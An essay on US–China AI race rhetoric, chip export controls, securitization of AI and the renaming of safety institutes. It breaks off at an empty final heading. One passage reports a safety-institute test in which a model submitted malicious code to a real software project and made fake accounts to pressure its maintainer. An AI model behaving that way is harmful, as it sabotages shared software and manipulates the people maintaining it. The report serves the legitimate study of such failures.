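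The people most afraid of AI and the people most eager to win the race share most of their assumptions about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their views the extinction doctrine and the dominance doctrine. Both groups expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps within a few years, but they disagree about whether its owner could control it, so the first group urges caution and the second urges haste. People who hold a third view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much of the work humans do without letting one country overpower the rest, so they have less reason to fear either extinction or defeat.

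An official can also accept the whole warning and still want to race. Suppose an American official values an American AGI that stays under control at 100, a Chinese one at 20 and a loss of control at 0, and thinks that the United States will win if it races and that whoever builds AGI has a 30% chance of losing control of it. If China will build AGI whatever the United States does, racing has an expected value of 70 and letting China win has an expected value of 14. Racing is still better if the chance of losing control is 90%, because the danger reduces both values by the same proportion.

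Now suppose China would hold back if the United States did, and the official values this outcome at 60. Racing is then better only if the chance of losing control is below 40%. A more frightening warning can change the official's mind in this case but not in the first, so the decision depends on the official's beliefs about China as well as about AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it brings a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They doubt the second and the fourth. They argue that very advanced AI might overpower a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. A rival that falls behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, since labs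 cannot yet keep out a determined state. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

These objections are not conclusive, because AI that improves itself quickly enough might open a large gap before anyone could react. But the belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo worries that if China thought American companies were about to reach AGI, it might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips.

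### China's plan and the American reaction

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Fear of AGI does not seem to have prompted the plan. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

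American fears of losing to China began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and others of how technology companies promoted the idea of a race. Some companies soon made use of this fear. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

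*The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Some researchers who warned about AI also warned at the time against describing its development as a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

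Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI to study how AI could strengthen national security. In 2021 the commission, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the country was not prepared for competition with China. It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. These recommendations made sense without any belief in AGI. But Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission, had earlier researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

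### The people behind the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. This was the most important American action against Chinese AI up to that point, and people worried about catastrophic risks contributed to it.

Matheny had led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four were working for Biden. Officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that Chhabra played a key role in designing the controls.

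Triolo traces the idea of chip controls partly to people who worried about AI safety. Training a powerful model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are much easier to count and withhold than software or ideas. Researchers therefore proposed controlling chips as a way to control AI, at first to stop anybody from misusing it. Triolo writes that they narrowed their focus to China in 2021 and 2022, as a state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Buchanan told an interviewer in December 2024 that his colleagues had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT, and mentioned the chip controls as an example, according to a Cipher Brief transcript.

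But the controls also had causes unrelated to AGI. Wolf said in the interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* that their stated purpose was to counter China's military modernization. Trump's first administration had already restricted exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. When that achieved little, the administration used an obscure rule in 2020 to extend the restrictions to foreign-made goods that relied on American technology. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China its best chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire, who led research at the national security commission and later joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China that these measures had shown the government had the tools to cut China off.

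Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally. He had approved the controls by early 2022. That August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official said the exercises made it clearer that the government had to act quickly, but were not the reason for the controls.

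The United States would therefore probably have imposed some restrictions on chipmaking equipment even without the warnings. The warnings are more likely to have led to the ban on selling the AI chips themselves. That ban extended the original plan, surprised people in the industry, and matched what researchers who feared AI had proposed. But nobody has shown that Biden's officials would have allowed the sales if those researchers had kept quiet.

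ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and AGI then became a more prominent motive. According to Transformer, senior officials grew worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials came back to China. That month, in its last days, his administration announced limits on chip sales to much of the world, partly to stop China from buying chips through other countries.

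### "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project

The clearest case of a warning that encouraged racing is "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected superintelligence to follow soon after and to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear weapons. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China.

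Aschenbrenner treated the danger of losing control of AI as another reason to get ahead. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe, while a country in a close race could not. He also argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States slows down when the time comes and China waits peacefully while it falls further behind. Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung question both assumptions in their October 2026 paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

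Soon after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which mainly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommended, but it does not show that his recommendation was insincere, since people often invest based on forecasts they believe.

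Amodei moved in a similar direction. Triolo quotes him as warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, deny its rivals the best chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. He supported this strategy partly because he took AI's power so seriously. (In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down.)

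In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Belfield had feared a campaign of this kind two years earlier. The commission clearly believed that AGI mattered enormously, and Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and others had done much to spread that belief. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, which suggests that they had some influence but does not prove it. The lab leaders' own predictions that AGI was only a few years away could just as easily have persuaded the commission.

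### A race without AGI

Several officials in Trump's second administration embrace the race but reject the idea that AGI is near, which makes it harder to blame the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined success as a large share of the world market and said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

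The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and "global dominance" as its aim. It recommends removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. A government might do all of these for purely commercial reasons. Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, during the calls for a slowdown.

These officials had evidence of Chinese competition that did not come from warnings about AGI. On the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed Chinese labs could compete with the leading American ones despite the chip controls. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, and Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it.

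Companies with products to sell had also promoted the race for years. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon's request for AI spending had risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay attacking AI safety regulation. He does not accept the warnings about extinction, but he was answering people who do, so the warnings may have led some opponents of the warnings to talk about China more. But Andreessen and the defence companies would have had reasons to talk about China anyway.

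R. David Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, does not think the race drives most American policy. He says the idea of a race is popular partly because it is simple, but that some people in both countries sincerely believe in it.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about the race since 2018, examined the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. He concluded that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe it and others may be exaggerating on purpose.

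China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, supports his view. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, mostly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The national five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

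The government's actions fit these documents, since it has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a national project to build AGI would probably require. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies. Funding levels support their argument. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

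Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely agree. They point out that neither country keeps its AI work as secret as the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which a country determined to win would hardly do. But they fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. The United States might then lose the race, the rivalry might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI.

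There are several reasons to be less sure about China's aims. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the government, which currently cares more about factories, could change its mind. China may also be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that betting everything on more computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason, China might start racing once it has enough chips.

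Much of this evidence also comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the book chapter, the article with Loke and the study behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and his co-authors rely on him. The agreement between these publications is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although Sheehan and other specialists on China independently say similar things.

Even if China is not racing to AGI, its rivalry with the United States is real. China has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, its best models are not far behind American ones, and the two countries were in a trade war before most politicians had heard of AGI. But it is doubtful that China is rushing to reach a point after which nobody else could catch up. The case for racing depends mostly on that claim, because racing is much harder to justify if China would hold back too.

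So far, the American effort seems to have done more to discourage caution in China than to start a rush to AGI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. At a meeting there, she heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### Did the chip controls reduce the risk?

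People disagree about whether the chip controls lowered or raised the risk. If the controls slowed China, they gave American labs a larger lead, and the labs could use the extra time to work on safety. But the controls may also have made China more hostile and given it a reason to build its own chip industry.

In the racing model, these effects can cancel out. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the controls increase the lead to 0.3, the chance falls to 40%. If they also raise the follower's enmity to 0.75, the chance returns to 60%. This assumes that the leader uses as much of its lead for safety as it can, which American labs competing with each other may not do.

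#### Evidence that they slowed China

Gregory Allen, who wrote *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that the original controls held the chips that could be sold to China at roughly the level of the best chips of early 2020. The controls were meant to limit what China could do later, so they could have worked even if Chinese AI kept improving at first. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that in December 2024 the best chips Chinese companies could make were still about five years behind the leaders.

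McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls are working and that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says China is "nanoseconds behind". Neither is a neutral judge, since McGuire helped to develop the policy and Huang would like to sell more chips in China. The Yale economist Pinelopi Goldberg has no such obvious interest. She used to be sceptical, but says her own research on semiconductors convinced her that past export controls and limits on Chinese investment slowed China down.

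DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese lab could build an excellent model with limited computing power. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears, because it doesn't show what the lab could have built with more.

#### Evidence that they leaked or backfired

Nvidia responded to the 2022 export controls by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and the United States did not ban these until a year later. The company's Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total sales fell from 21% to 13%. Smugglers supplied China with additional chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a report of vendors in Shenzhen who described deals involving hundreds or thousands of restricted chips.

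*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls to CoCom, the system that the United States and its allies used to keep technology from the Soviet Union. CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to break ranks, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The United States also kept expanding the new controls, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Japan and the Netherlands went along reluctantly.

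CSIS describes a "whole-of-nation effort" in China to stop depending on Western chips, and considers this more important than the smuggling. In a Kent Clark Center survey of economists, with answers weighted by confidence, 63% agreed that the export controls would substantially raise China's presence in the advanced chip industry over ten years, and 4% disagreed. According to a 2025 article in Phenomenal World, the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

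The controls are only partly to blame for this, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022. They probably made the project more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips a reason to buy domestic ones.

The controls also damaged relations between the two governments. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which a cornered China looks for new ways to pressure the United States, possibly over Taiwan. Triolo thinks the controls have also blocked progress on international safety rules, which could not work without China.

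#### Why the timing matters

Goldberg and the economists who expect China's chip industry to grow could both be right. The controls could cause a chip shortage in China for several years but eventually give it a stronger industry than it would otherwise have had. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 will care mostly about the shortage, while someone who expects it in 2040 will care more about the industry. The people who give the most urgent warnings therefore have the best reason to support the controls, provided they trust American labs to use the extra time well.

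The United States may suffer the harms of the controls and get little of the benefit. In August 2025 Trump reversed a ban on selling China one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips, in return for 15% of the revenue, and he later allowed sales of a more powerful one. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says that China's restrictions on rare earths had frightened the administration into a truce over technology. But the economist David Autor thinks China has firmly decided to stop depending on American chips, because it has itself begun to restrict purchases from Nvidia. If he is right, selling China more chips now will reduce its shortage but won't end its effort to replace them.

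## Does treating AI as a security matter push caution aside?

Security arguments have pushed some caution aside, most clearly in the United States, but governments have also used them to justify requiring tests of AI systems. The effect depends largely on what officials think the threat is. Safety rules that slow American companies can look like a dangerous handicap to officials who see AI as a contest with China, but like protection to those who worry about terrorists using AI or about the AI itself.

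### How a problem becomes a matter of survival

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars studied how an ordinary political problem becomes a security problem, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority, such as a president or a leading scientist, declares a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take exceptional measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial.

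The theory is about persuasion, so it applies whether or not the threat is real. Americans accepted wars and mass surveillance after terrorists killed about 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans that year and prompted no comparable response.

Warnings about AI often treat it as a security matter. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts from government, experts and the press. They distinguish language of threat, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, from language of risk, which treats harm as something to manage through ordinary rules. Of the labels they assigned to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3% concerned regulation and 1.6% militarization. For a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, the figures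 were 3.3% and 10.7%.

These numbers partly reflect who was writing, since a national security commission will discuss the armed forces whatever its view of AI. But they also show that officials in the same government, writing a few years apart, could describe AI as a hazard to regulate or as a weapon to acquire.

### Whose survival?

Anyone who declares a threat to survival also has to say whose survival is at stake. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied this choice in his doctoral dissertation. Its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A Sears 1987-2023*. An appeal to the survival of humanity favours joint restraint, because no country can protect everybody alone. An appeal to the survival of the nation favours competition, because each country's safety then seems to depend on being stronger than the others. (In the racing model, the second appeal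 raises enmity.)

Sears wanted to know why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity as a whole. He examined three cases in detail:

- attempts to put atomic energy under international control, from 1942 to 1946
- the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972
- AI, from 2014 onwards

He concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, since no world government can act for humanity. Three conditions influence which appeal they find convincing: how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic groups want to promote each appeal and how much influence they have, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these conditions favour the national appeal, great powers fear each other more than the common danger, and joint action fails.

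The atomic case shows how this can happen even when both sides understand the danger. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. It offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither trusted the other enough to accept its order. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the bomb as a dangerous technology that states adopted and then could not easily abandon, which may help explain why such a failure matters for so long.

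Sears also looked more briefly at other dangers. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reports that Sears thought the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on climate change, biodiversity loss, AI or the abolition of nuclear weapons. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter, and say that every attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has failed so far. The number of successes therefore depends heavily on how success is defined.

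It is also hard to tell whether national rhetoric causes rivalry or results from it. The United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of reasons to distrust each other in 1946, and less nationalistic speeches might not have helped. If AI is similar, people who warn about extinction cannot bring about cooperation just by appealing to humanity instead of the nation. Appealing to the nation could still do harm, because it gives leaders who already want to compete another argument.

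### Have AI labs lowered the standard of safety?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI labs and AI safety organizations have weakened the standards that protect people from dangerous machines. They accuse these groups of using "existential" risks and a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems. They call this "safety revisionism" because, in their view, the labs kept the terms of safety engineering but changed their meaning.

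Their standard of comparison comes from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal study of technological risk. He held that engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, while society should decide how much risk to accept. He thought that letting technical experts make that decision was a mark of an autocratic society. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

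Once society has set a limit, engineers can turn it into requirements. For example, an emergency shutdown system at the second-highest standard level of reliability may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most once in 10,000. Khlaaf and West say that AI labs' safety policies contain no comparable figures and that the labs choose their own limits without asking the public.

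They give the "safety case" as an example of a term whose meaning has changed. Traditionally, it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. An aircraft maker, for example, has to show that a specific design meets the rules for that kind of aircraft, and a test of vehicles in general would not be enough. AI labs use the same term for arguments that a general-purpose model will not cause a large catastrophe or undermine its developer's controls. A model could meet that standard and still be useless for identifying military targets.

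Khlaaf and West think armed forces are already making this mistake. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, but it looked at their general capabilities, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation. In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models handle Arabic poorly. Errors in the transcripts and translations can feed into other systems that recommend targets.

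A military buyer who ignores the difference between a capable model and a suitable one could get people killed. But Khlaaf and West do not show that warnings about extinction caused buyers to ignore it. They give no example of a weapon that would have failed a traditional review but passed because of a lab's safety case. Armed forces also have an obvious reason to want AI quickly, whether or not anyone thinks it could wipe out humanity. The American politicians most eager to speed up have often mocked the people who give the warnings. Khlaaf and West themselves quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

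Later events have also undermined their objection to "speculative" dangers. In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute describes this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). A traditional review of the model's intended use would probably not have covered such behaviour, so armed forces that use these models need both that kind of review and tests like the institute's.

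### Does deregulation make a country more secure?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, blames arguments about national security more than the language of safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should give up safety rules now, win the race and deal with the dangers later. He finds this belief among politicians and companies. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to impose "European-style regulations". Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, partly to protect national security, which OpenAI said state rules could undermine.

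At least one warning led directly to this argument. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, and that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Anthropic gave the government similarly mixed advice in 2025, asking officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment but also to develop the ability to test any powerful system quickly.

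China has given up less regulation, according to Abiri. In July 2023 it dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but kept security assessments and strict rules on political content. He thinks international agreements have also become weaker, because neither power wants a limit that might restrain it more than its rival. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, but he points out that its only binding commitment was to meet again.

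Abiri says the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead will last, regulation slows companies a great deal, and getting there first adds more security than rushing takes away.

He tests the first with data from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If a lead disappears that fast, a rule that delays a company by a month or two sacrifices little of lasting value. However, scores on chatbot comparisons and standard exams tend to bunch together as models approach the top, so they can hide differences on harder work. People who expect AI to start improving itself soon will also find the figures unpersuasive.

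On the second assumption, Abiri notes that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, starting in 1992. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner than firms that used the normal procedure. These cases show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but they don't show that it is faster than no regulation. The 1992 law also let the drug agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so extra funding produced much of the improvement.

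One of Abiri's own examples counts against his argument. To show that China also regulates AI, he mentions that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. That is a long time in AI, although later Chinese models passed the assessment within weeks. He also admits that badly designed rules do harm, and cites an estimate that American banking reforms after the financial crisis cost banks over $50 billion a year.

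The third assumption is the most important. Abiri argues that weak rules leave a country open to cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to biological weapons, and finally to AGI that nobody can control. Even a small increase in danger can cancel the benefit of speed. Suppose again that an American official values an American AGI at 100, a Chinese one at 20 and a loss of control at 0. With thorough testing, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and the winner has a 20% chance of losing control, so the expected value is 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. Dropping the tests raises the chance of winning to 72%, but doing so is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control stays below about 21.6%. If it rises to 25%, the expected value falls to about 58.

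The numbers are invented, and an official who thought testing would make the United States lose the race would get a different answer. The calculation also assumes that China does not respond. If China drops its own tests to keep up, the American chance of winning goes back to 70% and the extra danger remains. Abiri's title refers to this outcome.

He makes a stronger case about what deregulation would do than about how much of it security rhetoric has caused. Companies dislike regulation for ordinary commercial reasons, and would have found other arguments against it if they couldn't point to China. The rhetoric also doesn't always work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

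### Do people want to give up safety for speed?

Surveys suggest that voters do not want speed above all, which would mean that politicians who cut safety rules are not simply following them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

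People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features, and it was just as clear for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. In China it was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Respondents in these two leading AI powers were also the least enthusiastic about international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

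Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell people that a rival was ahead, so their study cannot show whether the preference for safety would survive that claim. An older experiment comes closer. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed about 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and reported the results in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

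- A national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk said the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning but appealed to the good of all people.

Afterwards, people said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only Musk's warning made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

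The official's call to stay ahead of China therefore failed to make people more hawkish, which is some evidence against the idea that security framing easily turns the public against caution. But everyone, including the people who saw no article, had already read about an arms race, so the framing may already have influenced them before the experiment began. Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, although both mentioned catastrophic war. The difference may come from the wording or the speaker, and one experiment is not enough to tell which. Hawking's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes, like Sears, that appeals to humanity can replace appeals to the nation.

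Framing may matter more when it concerns a particular weapon. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% of people supported autonomous weapons when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Only 41% supported them when they were described as offensive and no more effective. The two descriptions differ in effectiveness as well as purpose, so framing does not explain the whole gap.

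Overall, the public does not seem to be demanding that governments sacrifice safety. But officials and companies have more influence over the details of AI policy, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good education and senior jobs put less weight on safety than others did.

### What changed when the safety institutes lost their name

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which they had announced in November 2023 to test advanced models. The new names alone are weak evidence that security displaced safety. If only the names changed, the institutes would still have the same kind of staff looking for the same dangers, with at least as much access to models. Security displaced safety if the institutes stopped looking for some dangers and nobody else took over, if their findings came to influence companies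 less, or if they became stricter with foreign systems than with domestic ones.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at a summit in Paris. Politico's headline was *Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute*. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry.

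This was a real loss for people worried about discrimination by AI systems, but mostly a change of label for people worried about catastrophe. The institute still studies whether AI might escape human control, which is not really a conventional security problem. It started a £15 million fund for this research in July 2025, and its investigation of Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software project is part of the same work. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

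The institute has never had the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, so it did not lose that power when its name changed. Khlaaf and West would object that it tests general capabilities instead of fitness for a particular use, but they would have had the same objection under the old name.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. His complaint is almost the reverse of Abiri's, which shows that both sides can use security as an argument.

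The American centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it also took on the jobs of looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack. Such a report may be accurate and useful, but a body that has to promote American AI may find it awkward to publish equally harsh findings about American labs. The shift has therefore partly pushed caution aside, but the administration has not abandoned it, since the centre still runs its tests and the White House accord of September 2026 includes safety commitments.

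### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest case of a government invoking security to defeat a limit on AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage.

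On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

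The government has a reasonable argument. An army that depends on a contractor's software needs to know that the contractor will not change or withdraw it during an operation, and most people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how a country defends itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, describes the dispute as a conflict between civilian AI governance and states' demand to decide their own security policy. Khlaaf and West also object to technologists deciding how much risk society should accept, and Anthropic was trying to set such a limit. But no legislature or public debate had set a limit to replace Anthropic's.

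The government could have addressed its worry about depending on Anthropic by buying from another supplier. Instead it gave the company a label that could drive away other customers, which may discourage other labs from asking for limits. The effect on the risk of catastrophe is harder to judge. A ban on autonomous weapons might keep a dangerous system away from lethal force, but Anthropic's refusal could also send the work to a less careful supplier.

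### What security can add to caution

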